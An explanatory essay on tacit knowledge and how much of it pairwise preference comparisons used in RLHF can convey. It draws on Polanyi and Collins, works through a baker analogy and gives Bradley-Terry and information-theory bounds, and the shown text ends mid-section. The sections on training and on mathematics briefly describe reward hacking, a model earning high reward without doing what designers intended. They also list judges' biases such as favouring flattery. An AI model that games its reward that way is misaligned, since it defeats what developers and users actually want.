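# Which kinds of tacit human knowledge can pairwise preference feedback convey?

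## Tacit knowledge and pairwise comparison

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. A magazine editor relies on it when she compares two versions of a paragraph. She picks the better one within seconds, and would pick the same one again a month later. If a writer asks for her rule, she can offer a few maxims (put the news first, cut the adverbs), but a writer who follows them all may still produce the worse paragraph. Her *standard* is whatever she bases her choice on, whether or not she can state it.

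Developers of AI systems collect very large numbers of choices like hers. In a *pairwise comparison*, a person called the *judge* sees two items, here two outputs of a model, and says which is better. The *learner* is the person or machine that has to acquire the judge's standard from these choices, possibly with no other information. The editor, for example, might make ten thousand choices without explaining any of them. How much of her knowledge a learner can acquire this way depends partly on why she has left it unsaid, and people leave things unsaid for different reasons.

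### Skill and connoisseurship

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and his best-known statement of it is at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell."

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) used his stock example of a cyclist, who may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist has *focal* awareness of the ride as a whole and *subsidiary* awareness of the many small muscular acts that he relies on but does not attend to one by one. The two interfere with each other, so a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball loses the stroke. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts afterwards, and Polanyi granted that this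 may help in training, but a pupil who has practised them separately still has to discover how to combine them.

Recognition, he argued, has the same structure. We know a face at a glance, yet any description we give of it will usually fit millions of other people. The British police of his day built likenesses from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only when investigators showed a film of him walking about. This matters for collecting judgments, because what a judge can tell apart depends on what the judge gets to see.

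Polanyi distinguished skill, the "art of doing", from connoisseurship, the "art of knowing". His connoisseurs include the diagnostician, the taxonomist and the cotton-classer, who grades raw cotton. Martin Moleski, writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2019), quotes the passages from *Personal Knowledge* in which Polanyi describes athletes and dancers as critics of their own performances and connoisseurs as critics of specimens. He saw the two as related. He discusses connoisseurship within the chapter on skills, and a doctor who taps a patient's chest and listens is using both at once.

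The distinction between *judgment* (telling good work from bad) and *performance* (producing good work) matters for comparisons, however, because a pairwise comparison records only judgment. People often have one without the other. The editor may write flat prose herself, and a fine novelist may be a terrible judge of other people's drafts. A learner that has to perform therefore needs some further way to turn judgment into performance.

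Polanyi held that skill and connoisseurship can't be taught by precept alone and need practical examples. He also noted that when a teacher defines a word by pointing at things it applies to, the pupil has to work out what those things have in common, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. A pairwise comparison teaches in a similar way but gives slightly more information, because the judge picks one item and rejects another. However, the choice doesn't reveal which of the many differences between the two items mattered to the judge.

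### Collins's three kinds

Polanyi's slogan leaves it unclear why we cannot tell all that we know. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper on the concept, suggests he may have meant either that nobody can tell everything at one time or that some knowledge cannot be put into words at all. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from stating it.

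*Relational tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people could state but do not, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or have not noticed it. Collins found many examples among scientists learning to build a new type of laser. One admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In other cases, knowledge went unstated although nobody was hiding it. For example, Bob Harrison, who was building his first such laser, knew that certain electrical leads had to be "short". He made leads that he thought were short, but the laser did not work. To get them short enough, he had to mount large, heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Scientists later came to understand the leads in terms of inductance and could state the requirement as eight inches or less.

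*Somatic tacit knowledge* is knowledge that stays unspoken because of how human bodies and brains work. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi wrote down a rule for it, in which a rider who starts to tip should steer towards the side of the imbalance, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance (r ∝ v²/α). No human rider can use the rule, because they would fall before finishing the calculation. Collins suggests that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a rider would topple slowly enough to follow the rule from a booklet, so the obstacle is the speed of our nerves. He also gives the example of a touch typist who can find every key by touch but can't write out where the letters are when the keyboard is out of sight.

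*Collective tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a community holds and that people acquire by taking part in its life. Language is the clearest example. Another is the rule against walking too close to others in the street, which Collins connects with Wittgenstein's argument that rules do not contain the rules for their own application. What counts as too close varies with the circumstances, and a second rule for recognising the circumstances would need a third. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of the book, adds the example of a master baker. He says machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the decision about how imperfect a finished loaf can be and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no foreseeable way to do so for collective knowledge. Turner (2013), however, argues in *Taking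 the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that the explanation does not need a collective.

One activity can draw on several kinds of tacit knowledge. In Collins's account, riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to get through traffic, where the rider has to know what other road users expect. It may also involve relational knowledge, if the teacher forgets to mention that beginners should look well ahead and not down at the ground. The three kinds feel alike to the learner, which is Collins's explanation of why nobody had distinguished them before.

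The editor's standard is probably a mixture too, perhaps of house policy she has never thought to mention, an ear for rhythm, and a sense of what readers in her part of the world currently find pompous. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry describes a case that is nearly a pairwise comparison. A patient in a study of office visits explained her satisfaction with her doctor by saying that he was far kinder than her previous one. Henry points out that this verdict takes sophisticated collective knowledge of what counts as kind behaviour in a doctor. She gave it easily, but nobody could derive a general formula for kindness from it. A person can therefore express a verdict that rests on collective knowledge in a single choice, but this doesn't settle whether a learner can recover that knowledge from many such choices.

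### From a choice to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on such choices is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and adjusts itself to earn more. Ordinarily, a designer has to write the rule that assigns the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the goal from preferences between behaviours. For a language model, a program that produces text, the procedure is as follows.

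The model receives a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule to a pensioner, and produces two answers. Developers prefer to take both answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because models write differently and the judgments need to apply to the kind of text this model produces.

A judge then reads both answers and picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which the judge talked with the model and chose between two possible replies. Some interfaces also let the judge rate the strength of the preference on a scale of five or eight points. That would be *cardinal* feedback, which records how much better one item is, whereas *ordinal* feedback records only which item is better. In the Anthropic work, as in other projects Lambert describes, the developers discarded the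 strength ratings and kept only the choice. The choice doesn't show that the preferred answer is good, since both answers may be wrong and the judge may have picked the one that is less wrong.

The third step is *preference learning*, in which the developers fit a model to the comparisons so that it predicts which item a judge would choose. The result is a *reward model*, a second program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Because it works from the text, it can score answers that no judge has seen.

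Finally, the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. No human judge needs to read these answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide training on a very large number of answers.

In Polanyi's terms, the reward model is an attempt to reproduce a judge's connoisseurship, and the last step is an attempt to turn that connoisseurship into skill. The learner never watches the judge at work, as an apprentice would. It practises against an imitation of the judge, so it also practises towards any mistakes in the imitation. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general hazard, called reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

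### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model has to give out scores, but the judges supplied only choices. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a score, and that the probability of a judge choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With s(A) and s(B) for the two scores and exp for the exponential function, it reads:

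P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

When the scores are equal the probability is one half. As A pulls ahead it climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Turned round, the same formula gives the gap between the scores as the natural logarithm of the odds:

s(A) − s(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If judges choose paragraph A over paragraph B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the gap between the paragraphs' scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A gap of 2 would correspond to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

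The formula also predicts judges' choices for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 1.0, and B leads a third paragraph C by 1.0, then A leads C by 2.0 and judges should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The formula assumes that one score per item can account for all of the judges' choices.

Purely ordinal answers can produce distances because the answers don't all agree. A single choice of A over B doesn't show how much better A is, but a hundred choices that split 73 to 27 suggest a smaller gap than a hundred that split 95 to 5. The fitting procedure uses this by giving the reward model a penalty for each recorded choice, equal to −ln of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If the model scores A 1.0 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when a judge picks A and 1.31 when a judge picks B. For the hundred choices that split 73 to 27, the total penalty is lowest when the gap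 is exactly ln(73/27), so minimizing the penalty recovers the right distance.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

The main attraction of pairwise comparison is that nobody has to state the standard. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what reward rule would suit a robot helping people around the house, and it is hard to know where to begin. Lambert goes further and calls it effectively impossible to capture complex human values in one reward function. When somebody can state the rule, developers often don't need a judge. For example, if the request is for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can produce one poem that follows the rule and one that doesn't, and label the pair itself. Polanyi similarly thought that connoisseurship survived in laboratories only because nobody had managed to replace it with measurement.

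Comparisons also require less of people than ratings or demonstrations do. To rate a paragraph seven out of ten, an editor needs a scale that she applies consistently over time and that other editors share. To say which of two paragraphs is better, she needs only the two paragraphs, and she can prefer one that she could never have written. A *demonstration*, a performance of the task that the learner can watch or copy, requires even more than a rating, because someone has to be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner working from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

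In practice, judges draw on both tacit knowledge and explicit rules. Developers who buy comparisons from a data company agree with it on long written instructions that spell out priorities and awkward cases, so part of the standard behind each choice began as an explicit policy. Choices can also reflect biases that neither the developer nor the judge would want to defend. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, a preference for flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its first few words. A judge who never has to give reasons passes these biases on along with any tacit knowledge.

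## What each kind of tacit knowledge demands of a teacher

Suppose a baker agrees to train a learner she will never meet, who might be an apprentice in another town or a computer program. Every day an assistant brings her two loaves. She handles, cuts and tastes them, then says which is better. The assistant sends the learner her verdict and a photograph of each cut loaf, but doesn't send the recipe, her reasons or any of the bread.

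The baker knows at least three things that she has never put into words. She uses high-protein flour, and has never mentioned it because everyone who has worked for her uses the same kind. She can feel when dough has been kneaded enough. And she knows what her town counts as a good loaf. In Collins's terms, her knowledge of the flour is relational tacit knowledge, her feel for the dough is somatic, and her knowledge of the town's taste is collective.

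### Five conditions

How much of this can reach the learner depends on five conditions. They do not come from Polanyi, Collins or the literature on RLHF. They come from following a verdict along its route, from the judge's senses to the learner's own attempts, and asking at each stage what could go missing. A standard can pass through comparisons if:

1. the judge can perceive the difference;
2. the pairs differ in it;
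3. what the learner receives contains it;
4. the circumstances on which the verdict depends are on record, or stay constant;
5. the learner has some other way to produce the better item, such as practice or search.

A judge who cannot perceive a difference can only guess about it. If one loaf has slightly more salt than another and the baker cannot taste the difference, her choices will split evenly between them. The learner will correctly infer that the extra salt makes no difference to her, but her customers may be able to taste it.

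The learner also cannot learn about a difference that never occurs among the pairs. If every loaf comes from one oven, the learner cannot work out from her verdicts, however many she gives, what she would think of bread from a cooler one. Features that always occur together cause a related problem. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse picture in its training data carried one. If the assistant always photographs the winning loaf on the nicer board, the learner can predict every verdict from the board.

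The learner's record also has to contain the feature or something that reliably goes with it. For example, the baker may reject a loaf for its sour smell, which a photograph doesn't capture.

Unrecorded circumstances cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the town likes a dark crust on everyday bread and a pale one at weddings, so the baker picks the darker loaf 90% of the time when she has everyday bread in mind and 10% of the time when she is thinking of a wedding. If 70% of the comparisons concern everyday bread and nobody records which ones, the learner sees the darker loaf win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale that is a gap of about 0.7, a mild preference for dark crusts. But the baker's preference is strong on every occasion, a gap of about 2.2 in one direction or the other. The assistant could avoid mixing the two by asking only about everyday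 bread, but then the learner would know nothing about weddings.

The last condition matters only to a learner that has to perform as well as judge. An apprentice might bake hundreds of loaves and keep the methods that score well, and a language model can produce a thousand answers almost as easily as one. A teacher who is present can shorten the search with hints, which a verdict on two finished loaves doesn't contain. In a summary of his own work in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins describes a veterinary surgeon who searched six times for a ferret's uterus, failed to find it and closed the wound. The surgeon could not have given a novice rules for finding organs, but could have said that about six attempts are enough.

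### The flour, the dough and the town

Putting the five questions to each of the three things the baker knows gives different patterns of failure.

| | The flour | The feel of the dough | The town's idea of a good loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the baker perceive the difference? | Yes, in the finished loaf | Yes, with her hands | Yes |
| Do the pairs differ in it? | No, unless someone brings in loaves made with other flour | Yes, if some batches are under-kneaded | Yes |
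| Do the photographs contain it? | Only its effects | Only its effects | Mostly |
| Are the circumstances on record or constant? | Roughly constant | Only in part, since flour and weather change how ready dough feels | No |
| Can the learner produce the better loaf? | Yes, by trying flours | With hands and long practice | Yes, for occasions like those in the record |

The problem with the flour is that it never varies, which is easy to fix. The assistant can buy a few loaves made with weak flour. These will probably look flatter, and the learner will come to reject flat loaves from the verdicts. The learner still has to work out that flour is the cause, because old yeast can also flatten a loaf, but a week of baking with different flours should show which is responsible. The baker could have saved all this effort by explaining the flour in one sentence. Relational knowledge mostly requires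 a teacher to notice what she knows and be willing to say it.

Comparisons do have an advantage when the baker has nothing to say about a choice because she has never thought about it. She may, for example, have inherited her flour order from the previous owner. If the assistant varies the flour and labels each photograph with the flour used, both the learner and the baker can discover from her verdicts that flour matters.

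Preference feedback fails to convey the feel of dough for a different reason. The baker judges the dough by touch, hours before there is a loaf to photograph, and the photographs don't record what she felt. Comparing them may teach a learner that loaves with a tight crumb lose the comparison, but not how dough feels when the crumb is going to be tight. To pass on that judgment, the baker would need a learner who can handle the same dough, or at least a mixer that measures resistance.

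But the apprentice may not need the baker's own feel for dough, only one that works. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, the science educator Taber (2013) argues that people learn to ride a bicycle mainly through feedback from their own bodies. They keep trying until they find what works, while an experienced rider offers some general advice and a lot of encouragement. If that is right, an apprentice who bakes every day and is told which results the baker prefers could develop a feel for dough without anyone passing it on. The baker's comparisons would show the apprentice what to aim for, and handling the dough would teach the apprentice how to achieve it. A program with no hands would learn only what to aim for.

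The town's taste is almost the reverse case. It concerns how a loaf looks, so photographs capture much of it, and the baker expresses it every time she chooses. But her choice depends on context the photographs don't show. An uneven loaf looks handmade at the Saturday market but careless at a hotel breakfast, and it may look fake everywhere once the supermarket starts selling uneven loaves. The assistant can label the photographs by occasion, but someone has to decide which occasions to distinguish, and the town's taste will keep changing after the labelling is done.

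New occasions are harder still. Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, recounts Collins's example of continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 "in the same way". The right continuation is usually 10, 12, 14, 16, but sometimes it is "who do we appreciate?" The four numbers don't determine which is right, and people who get it right rely on having grown up among others who do. The learner faces the same problem when somebody orders bread for a funeral and the record contains only markets and weddings.

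### Machines and communities

Collins asked more broadly whether machines can have tacit knowledge at all. According to Cardiff University's summary of his 2007 paper "Bicycling on the Moon", he argues that somatic limits have no consequences for putting knowledge into machines, but that collective knowledge depends on a capacity that people have and no known or foreseeable machine has.

Collins's argument about somatic knowledge treats the body as a mechanism. A cyclist's nerves are too slow to apply Polanyi's formula, but a machine need not have that limit. The philosopher Charles Lowney explains in the Polanyi Society's journal that Collins counts building a machine that performs a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit, and that he sees no obstacle in principle even to a machine that plays soccer.

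Collins thinks collective knowledge is different because the community keeps revising what counts as doing the right thing in a given situation. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished *mimeomorphic* actions, which a person can reproduce by repeating the movement, from *polimorphic* actions, which have to take a different form as the social situation changes. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives a salute as an example of the first and a greeting as an example of the second. Anyone who copies the arm movement has saluted, but someone who greets everybody with the same words and gestures will sooner or later seem to be joking, hostile or mad. A machine can copy movements, but Collins argues that it would have to take part in the community's life to know how the form of a polimorphic action should change.

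The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed that the designers of a home bread-making machine captured a master baker's tacit knowledge in the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by comparing the actions involved in making bread with and without the machine. They concluded that it mimics only a few of the baker's actions, all of a kind that can be copied. The rest of its success comes from the people around it, including some whom the master baker does not need. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" fitted into a rearranged world. Similarly, if the loaves made by the baker's distant learner sell, it may be because a shopkeeper decides which ones to put out on which day.

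People can take part in a community without doing what its members do. In imitation games, which Cardiff University also summarises, questioners tried to tell from people's answers who had a certain ability and who was pretending. Colour-blind people passed as having normal colour vision, because they had heard people talk about colour all their lives. But people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, because they had rarely met anyone who had it. People can evidently learn a great deal from talk alone, which makes it harder to be sure what a language model, trained on an enormous amount of written talk, must be missing.

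Collins's ranking also changes when machines must learn only from comparisons. Engineers can build a bicycle-riding robot because they can give it sensors and a formula, but they could not build one from pairs of cycling photographs and a verdict on each pair. Comparisons therefore convey somatic knowledge poorly, at least when the learner cannot sense what the judge senses, even though Collins considers this knowledge open to machines. He considers collective knowledge closed to them, yet a judge can easily express it in a choice. The difficulty is that these verdicts depend on the circumstances and quickly go out of date.

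### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne, a sociologist and a computer scientist, apply the argument to language models. Their main evidence is an earlier study in which Collins sent a paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper disputed that their instruments, which send light through a vacuum, could detect the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists chose not to study it.

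Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, seven of which came from the physicists themselves. The physicists mentioned subtle signs in the style. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across anything similar by him. They said that he had little record of achievement, and that the journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited one another. They also considered the paper a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind now outdated. Collins added the eighth reason, that training directs physicists' attention towards some journals and away from others.

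Somebody could measure one or two of these, for example by counting self-citations, but would then have to decide how many are too many. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire such judgments mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models don't take part in. A model's training text might make fringe ideas look improbable, but it would do the same to every radical idea at first, because nobody has written about it yet. Physicists leave room for exceptions. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and other physicists seriously considered Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed.

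Suppose the same physicists went through several thousand pairs of new papers and said which of each pair they would rather read. The study showed that they can tell fringe papers from others, and the pairs would differ in this respect if someone made sure to include fringe papers. Much of what the physicists go by is in the document: the style, the journal, the pattern of citations, the attack on relativity. The author's standing isn't in the document, but a publication record would be a fair substitute. A learner could probably predict most of the physicists' choices without hearing their conversations, and in that sense the comparisons would convey something missing from the written record.

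The comparisons would convey physicists' judgment only as it stood when they were collected. "Past its sell-by date" describes a paper's place in a discussion, which changes as the discussion continues. The pairs would also include few unknown Einsteins, so the learner would see few examples of the exceptions that physicists make. Someone would have to keep collecting comparisons from physicists who were still talking to one another. The judge can then participate in the community on the learner's behalf, but someone still has to participate.

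Collins and Thorne accept that trainers may insert elements of spoken discourse into a model "by hand", and comparisons are one way of doing so. Collins's own history suggests why comparisons might help. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and passed as one of them in an imitation game, yet he and Thorne say he still lacks something needed to sort papers as physicists do, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Physicists' choices between papers would be a direct record of this ability, which all that conversation did not fully give him.

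### The goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also cite an experiment with the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the one with a car behind it rather than a goat. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap, which raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In 2023 Colin Fraser found that ChatGPT still recommended swapping when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. About a year later, language models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne think the models had picked up the answer from online discussion, or that developers had put it in.

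To test this, the researchers wrote a version that nobody had discussed, in which a few survivors play the game after the apocalypse. In late April 2025 they gave it to 20 language models, and all 20 recommended swapping. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The researchers also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then gave them the new version. They discarded four of the 14 replies, two because they had no explanation and two because the respondents got stuck disputing the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

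The discarded replies can't explain a difference this large. Even if all four count as failures, the score is 10 out of 14 against 0 out of 20. The models were not all independent of one another, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

The meaning of the difference is less clear. Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more of what they know, so that "the intelligence is in the humans". But many novels and survival guides describe the usefulness of goats in a disaster, so this knowledge is not confined to small groups. The models had probably read about it and failed to apply it. That is closer to what Collins and Thorne call *overshadowing*, where a familiar problem is so common in the training text that the model overlooks a change to it. They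 concede that the result could be described that way. They also report a result that fits their account badly. Collins made up a variant in which the doors stay opaque but the goats defecate on the way into their boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They write that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

Their prediction is also hard to test. They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two because their own paper will have put it into the written record, so success on that version would not count against them. Only a new model's success on a new, unpublished puzzle could count against them.

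The experiment illustrates one of the five conditions, that the two answers in a pair must differ in the respect being taught. A judge might well prefer an answer that takes the goat's milk into account to one that doesn't. But developers usually draw both answers from the model they are training, and all 20 models in the experiment gave essentially the same advice. The paired answers would not have differed on the goat's milk, so the judge could not have expressed that preference.

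### Mathematics in 2026

Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call *hypernormal* science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules should not contribute to such fields, for example molecular biology. In other fields, they say, models fail as soon as a new kind of question comes up.

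AI has since produced new mathematics. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases. In July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, that a short calculation can check. In the other case, AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit draft proofs and the proof-checking program Lean tests every edit. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

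These results count against the claim that models improve only by absorbing what people have written. The Jacobian conjecture had a large literature, but the answer was not in it. Whether the results fall under the exception for hypernormal research depends on how broadly that exception is defined. Mathematicians do agree on what a proof is. But Collins and Thorne describe hypernormal research as limited by time and resources, not by creativity, which is an odd description of the search for a counterexample that had eluded people for decades. If every field in which a machine succeeds is classified afterwards as hypernormal, no success could count against the claim.

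It is better to say, more narrowly, that machines can do without the community where an exact test decides what counts as success. Chuma and colleagues describe an old dispute over whether such a test is enough. Polanyi held that a scientist could not search for an unknown solution without some tacit foreknowledge of it. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, replied in 1976 that a search needs only a generator of candidates and a test that recognises a solution. Chuma and colleagues, who are also promoting a computer memory of their own design, think the new systems show that Simon was half right. In their view, the test is explicit, but the search still relies on a learned sense of where to look that nobody can state, so the tacit part has moved into the network.

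Collins's claim about collective knowledge still holds for judgments that proof checkers don't make for the mathematical community, such as which results deserve attention. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that AI solutions often come from people who cannot answer questions about them or give talks on them, and that these solutions lead to fewer seminars and collaborations.

A machine with a reliable way to tell better from worse can search for and find things that no teacher could have demonstrated. In mathematics, a proof checker provides that test, so the machine doesn't have to learn it from a human judge. A machine trained on the baker's comparisons would have only an imitation of her standard to guide its search, which creates a risk of reward hacking.

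### Disputes over the three kinds

Several critics doubt that Collins divides tacit knowledge correctly. They are most suspicious of the relational kind, which Taber calls an "interloper". If a baker knows that she uses strong flour but doesn't say so, the knowledge is explicit for her, and her apprentice is ignorant of it. Some philosophers therefore suggest that anyone who calls knowledge "tacit" should specify for whom and at what time. Lynch, in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the relational kind worth studying because it exposes such ambiguities, although Collins considers it the least interesting of the three.

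The objection is sound and matters in practice. Collins's heading covers a baker who keeps her choice of flour secret, one who thinks it too obvious to mention, and one who has never noticed that it matters. A learner can ask the second baker, but the third cannot answer, so only an experiment with different flours will help. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton goes further and questions whether cases like the third baker's are knowledge at all. Some laser builders got their leads short enough only by copying a design that worked, and Thornton points out that none of them seems to have known anything about the leads.

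Thornton also objects more generally to Collins's claim that a cyclist's knowledge becomes "not quite so tacit" once a robot can ride by formula. He calls this action at a distance, because the robot changes nothing about the cyclist. He thinks Collins has shifted from describing what people know to describing the tasks they perform. This correction is useful for anyone collecting comparisons, because whether engineers could one day mechanise kneading doesn't affect whether a particular baker's verdicts, sent with photographs, convey how dough should feel.

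Critics also question the claim that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge. Taber argues that if people can detect the cues that tell them how to behave, somebody could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine. Collins would reply that no list of cues includes the rules for its own use. This is a strong argument against written instructions, but a weaker one against a learner that works from examples rather than a list. Such a learner would still have to guess how the examples apply in a new setting such as a funeral.

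Lowney (2026), in *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy*, draws a different boundary between people and machines. He thinks neural networks closely resemble Polanyi's structure of tacit knowing but lack a living body in which to experience meaning. He allows that machines can imitate skills such as driving, so his point about experience does not predict which verdicts a learner would get wrong. In an earlier review for the Polanyi Society, he suggested that craft skills may be closer to collective knowledge than Collins allows, because the things craftspeople make have meanings for other people. When the baker feels with her hands that the dough is ready, she is judging it ready for the kind of loaf her town likes.

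Budding asks whether a language model can have tacit knowledge of its own. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule operates inside it without being written there. Davies set three requirements. The inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs that are related in meaning must lead to their outputs through a single internal cause. For example, one mechanism must handle every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. Those inputs must also share a physical property that sends them to that mechanism.

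Davies thought that neural networks failed the last requirement, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes relaxing the requirement so that similar representations are enough, since modern language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways. As evidence, she cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most rewordings of the question and left most unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if a single internal cause lay behind all the answers. Budding acknowledges that the edits sometimes failed to spread or spread too far, and that other researchers found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the cause.

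Her conclusion is compatible with Collins and Thorne's because she uses "tacit" differently from them. People know explicitly where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a model could hold thousands of such facts tacitly in Davies's sense without being able to tell which physics papers to ignore. Davies's definition is more helpful for checking what a learner has learned from comparisons. Two learners might predict the baker's verdicts equally well, one through a single internal factor that responds to crust colour and the other by memorising the photographs. Altering that factor should change the first learner's predictions for every loaf where colour matters, while altering one memorised photograph should change only one of the second learner's predictions.

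## What can be recovered from comparisons mathematically

Each of the baker's verdicts is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A *bit* is the information in such an answer when both answers are equally likely. Each comparison therefore gives the learner at most one bit, and less if the learner already had reason to expect one answer over the other.

### How many comparisons a standard takes

Suppose the learner wants to know how the baker would rank 20 loaves. There are 20! (20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1) possible orders, or about 2.4 billion billion. Each comparison can at best halve the number of remaining orders, so the baker has to make at least log₂(20!) comparisons, which is about 61. A learner who chooses each pair based on the earlier answers can get close to this minimum.

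Ranking the loaves takes many more comparisons if the baker makes mistakes. If a random quarter of her verdicts are wrong, each verdict carries 1 − h(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) measures the uncertainty that the errors introduce. The ranking then takes at least 324 comparisons.

Gu and Xu (2023) proved in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* that even the simple information limit is too low for very long lists, which need about 24% more comparisons at this error rate. The extra comparisons confirm that each item belongs ahead of its neighbour. Their result assumes that the judge has a fresh chance of being right each time a question is repeated. If the baker would make the same mistake every time, asking again is useless, and no method can reliably put a long list in exactly the right order.

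A learner that already knows how the items are related needs far fewer comparisons. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each item has a known position in a multidimensional space and that the judge prefers items closer to an ideal point. For the baker, the dimensions might be crust colour and crumb openness, and the ideal point would be her perfect loaf. Ranking 1,000 loaves without this structure takes about 8,500 bits. With two known dimensions, only about n⁴/8 orders of n loaves are possible, so ranking 1,000 takes about 37 bits.

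Jamieson and Nowak compare recovering preferences from comparisons to an eye test. An optician finds a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, because the optician already understands how lenses vary.

The saving depends on choosing the pairs well. If the assistant drew pairs of the 1,000 loaves at random, their bound implies that it would need about 353,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to have even a 50% chance of determining the whole order. A learner that only has to predict most of the baker's verdicts needs far fewer, but it still benefits from asking about loaves it is unsure of.

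Comparisons are therefore an efficient way to locate a standard among possibilities the learner can already represent, but a slow way to teach it what the possibilities are. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. It shows that a large but finite set of choices may not come close to revealing a person's true preferences, even where an infinite set would reveal them perfectly, so the learner also needs some theory of what preferences can be like.

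Real judges' choices seem to have a fairly simple structure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets of comparisons between AI answers, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They described the differences between answers using 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. Predictions based only on these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. A few features thus account for much of what judges go by in such conversations, though they miss about a third of what the reward model captured.

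### Features that never differ or never reach the learner

Suppose a loaf's score is a weighted sum of its features, say crust darkness and saltiness, each measured from 0 to 10:

s(loaf) = w₁ × darkness + w₂ × saltiness

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the baker's standard, and the learner has to work them out. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between two loaves is then:

s(A) − s(B) = w₁ × (difference in darkness) + w₂ × (difference in saltiness)

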